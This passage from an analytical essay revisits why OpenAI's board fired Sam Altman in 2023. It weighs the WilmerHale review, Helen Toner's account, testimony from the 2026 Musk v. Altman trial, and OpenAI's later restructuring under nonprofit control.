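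Hao also supplied two points missing from Allyn's account. She said that one faction feared AI as a threat to human existence, and she attributed the timing of the break to ChatGPT's popularity, which convinced the commercial side that it should release more. The other side saw 100 million people using a tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that its fears were justified. Yet she said "We have no idea, absolutely no idea" when Hendrix asked whether anyone knew why the board had fired Altman.

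The biggest difficulty for the two-camp account, in which OpenAI was divided between idealists and techies, is that 97% of the staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The idealists may have been a small group with a large share of the board. Or many of them may have signed for other reasons, such as the share sale, pressure from colleagues, or fear that OpenAI would collapse and its research would move to Microsoft.

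Refusing to sign the letter also didn't mean supporting the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Sutskever and Leike's team, did not sign, but he agreed that the directors should resign. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner objected to details of the letter, especially what it failed to ask for about the new board's independence. Signing didn't necessarily mean approving of Altman's approach, either. Leike resigned in 2024 and wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

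## 2024 to 2026: later evidence on Allyn's account

In November 2023, Allyn left open why the board had fired Altman and whether a nonprofit could keep controlling a company that investors valued at nearly $90 billion. Much more evidence is now available on both questions.

On the first question, the directors' exact complaint about Altman matters. They could have disagreed with him about a particular product or the speed of releases, as Allyn's sources suggested. They could also have thought he was dishonest with them in general, or that he misled them about safety procedures, for instance by saying a model had passed a review when it hadn't. People can honestly disagree about how fast to release a product, but a chief executive who wrongly says a model passed a review is either careless or lying.

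### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Sam Altman's firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported.

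According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a "loss of trust" between Altman and the directors, and found that it did not result from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. Brad Lightcap had ruled out much of this list in his memo of 18 November, but he did not mention the pace of development, which Allyn's sources said was the subject of the quarrel. If the finding is right, Allyn's article of 20 November was wrong to say that the board removed Altman over a rift about safety and speed.

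WilmerHale also concluded that the board had accurately stated its reasons on 17 November. The directors' real reason was therefore their complaint that Altman was not consistently candid, though they said little about it.

OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's report, in six short paragraphs with no examples. Readers can't tell from it why the directors had stopped trusting Altman, or whether he had misled them. The committee belonged to a board formed under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI announced on the day it released the summary that he would become a director again. But D'Angelo, who knew why he had voted to fire Altman, was still a director at the time.

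Bloomberg Law's headline that the inquiry "clears" Altman overstates the finding. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether they had good grounds for firing him. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

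### Toner's account

Helen Toner gave her version in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show on 28 May 2024. The host said Toner had kept quiet on advice during the investigation, which helps explain why reporters had heard so little from the directors.

Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at OpenAI and in some cases lied outright to the board. She gave these examples:

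- The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
- "On multiple occasions" he gave them inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so they could not know how well those processes worked.
- After Toner published her paper comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

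The example about safety processes is the only one that directly concerns safety. Toner complained that Altman had not told the directors about the release of ChatGPT, but she did not say he should have waited. She also said that the content of her paper had nothing to do with the firing, and that the paper mattered because Altman had lied about it while the directors were already discussing whether to remove him.

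By Toner's account, those discussions became serious in October 2023, when two executives told the directors they couldn't trust Altman. The executives used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and documents to support their claims, though Toner said they had since tried to play it down. After several weeks, all four directors concluded they could no longer believe what Altman told them. The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers before firing him, because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them.

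*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that she also disputed the speculation that the directors had acted out of sudden alarm at a new and more powerful system.

A book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gives a more precise example of the safety complaint. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the book, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that the committee had approved only one. The directors could have been angry about this even if they did not think the other two were dangerous.

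Toner also explained why employees almost unanimously supported Altman, a level of support that is hard to reconcile with Allyn's picture of a company divided into two camps. She said people inside OpenAI heard that either Altman would return at once with a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. Some stood to make a lot of money from the coming share sale. Others, she said, had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him. Toner had lost the fight and had a strong incentive to believe that the employees had not really rejected her decision, so her account of their motives is weaker evidence than her account of her own.

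Taylor and Summers replied to an article that Toner and McCauley had written for The Economist. According to Business Insider, Taylor and Summers repeated WilmerHale's finding on safety and the pace of development, and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" over the previous six months. But neither had been a director before the firing, and a finding that the board wasn't worried about unsafe products does not address the complaint that Altman had given the board false information.

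### Testimony under oath

Several of the people involved later testified in Musk v. Altman, a trial that began in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission he had paid for. Musk's lawyers raised the firing to argue that Altman could not be trusted.

Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal, only a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to AP's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). She said the process started when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns. McCauley, also on video, listed "buckets of concerns" that included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. Piedmont Exedra reported that she also described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She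 thought the board was losing its ability to oversee the commercial arm just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

That last remark connects oversight with safety more directly than anything in the WilmerHale summary. In McCauley's view, OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. She worried about what might happen later if the directors couldn't rely on what they were told, which is different from thinking that Altman had released something too soon.

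Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said this had created an environment "not conducive" to the company's goals, including building AGI safely. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reports that he had gathered evidence for about a year, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Either way, his concerns went back to roughly the time of ChatGPT's launch. That timing would fit Allyn's emphasis on ChatGPT, but the memo's reported complaints are about Altman's conduct.

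Sutskever also testified that he had changed sides because he feared OpenAI would otherwise "have been destroyed", and he called his decision a "Hail Mary". In saying this, he gave a reason for wanting Altman back but did not retract what he had written about him. Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), so he had a strong financial reason not to damage the company's chief executive.

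Mira Murati gave the clearest testimony about a safety procedure. She said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, since Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a very similar allegation about it. But Murati was describing what Altman told her, and the directors could have acted on it only if they knew about it.

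The deployment safety board's reviews do not seem to have been very rigorous. Toner said its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's trial log, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman. The directors may have cared less about the model, though, than about what they learned about him from the episode.

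Altman denied trying to deceive anyone. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he testified that he and the board had stopped trusting each other and had "a big difference of opinion", and he said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He did not say in that answer what they disagreed about.

| Source | Dispute over a product or speed | Dishonesty in general | Dishonesty about safety procedures |
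|---|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale summary | Ruled out as the cause | Lost trust was the cause; no finding on whether Altman lied | Not mentioned |
| Toner on The TED AI Show | Not among her reasons | Supported | Supported |
| Toner at the trial | "No one single cause" | Supported | No specific allegation in AP's report |
| McCauley at the trial | Not among her listed concerns | Supported | Feared for oversight as the stakes rose |
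| Sutskever at the trial | Not among his reported complaints | Supported | Said Altman's conduct hindered the safe building of AGI |
| Murati at the trial | No claim reported | Supported, from her own dealings with him | Supported, for one model |
| Altman at the trial | A "difference of opinion", subject unstated | Denied deceiving the board | Denied deceiving the board |

The directors' accounts agree most on the complaint that Altman was generally dishonest. They support the view that this included dishonesty about safety procedures, but give little support to the idea that a quarrel over speed caused his firing. Toner's account and the WilmerHale summary are compatible, because a board can object to a false report about a safety review without thinking the product is unsafe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said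 that if the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

Allyn's sources could still have been right that people at OpenAI were arguing about speed. When Jan Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. But neither was on the board, and both were describing changes at the company over several years.

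### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she agreed and dismissed the case, according to NPR's report *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer promised to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, according to Fortune (2026).

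The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or why the board fired Altman. Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury could have ruled on both without deciding the reason for the firing. The judge had also told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The trial did add sworn testimony, which the jury's decision neither confirmed nor rejected.

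### What became of nonprofit control

Allyn's other open question, whether the structure could last, has a clearer answer. Nonprofit control survived, but with narrower powers.

Investors had no vote on OpenAI's nonprofit board. According to The Fletcher School, though, several of them invested $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary for-profit business. That December OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that a big part of Altman's plan was to make the company independent of the board that had fired him, though almost all of its members had changed by then.

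In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees about the decision and said it followed discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit alone now appoints the board of the commercial company, according to NBC News' *A nonprofit on top, billions below*. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, said that the nonprofit previously controlled the company's management and the mission came before profit in everything, whereas the mission now has to come first only in decisions about safety and security.

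This might matter if another board lost trust in its chief executive. The 2023 directors could fire Altman directly because they no longer believed him, without having to show that any product was unsafe. A nonprofit board in the same position today would presumably have to work through the company's directors, who may weigh profit as well as the mission unless the decision counts as a safety or security decision.

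The nonprofit does have real power in that narrower area, because its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice "formally requested a delay", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Kolter also told the court that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, so his experience does not cover the period before the firing. If the 2023 dispute had really been about speed, a committee like this would have let the directors slow a release without firing anyone.

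Microsoft got only a non-voting observer's seat on the nonprofit's board after Altman's return, and gave it up in July 2024. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said that Nadella had been "instrumental" in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He said he had wanted clarity from the board and had prepared to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary. Altman testified that if OpenAI held back some of its research for safety reasons, Microsoft could not sell it either. This evidence falls short of showing that OpenAI was "sort of an arm of Microsoft", as Allyn described it.

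### Allyn's later reporting

Musk used nearly the same description in his original complaint, calling OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. NPR quoted the phrase in a report on the lawsuit on 1 March 2024, a week before OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings. Juliana Kim wrote the report, with Allyn credited as a contributor (Kim, 2024), and Michigan Public (2024) carried it.

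In May 2024 Allyn published a statement by the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to lend her voice to ChatGPT and then heard OpenAI use a very similar one, according to Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*. The story again concerned Altman's conduct, but not the board. Allyn does not appear to have returned to the reason for the firing after his broadcast of 30 November 2023, in which he said that people close to the company attributed it to the speed of releases.

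Other NPR journalists covered the trial. John Ruwitch reported on Altman's testimony, with a contribution from Rachael Myrow of the San Francisco station KQED, and later on the verdict. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Altman was asked whether he always told the truth and admitted that there were probably times when he did not. Neither of Ruwitch's reports mentions that OpenAI's board had once fired Altman for a lack of candour.
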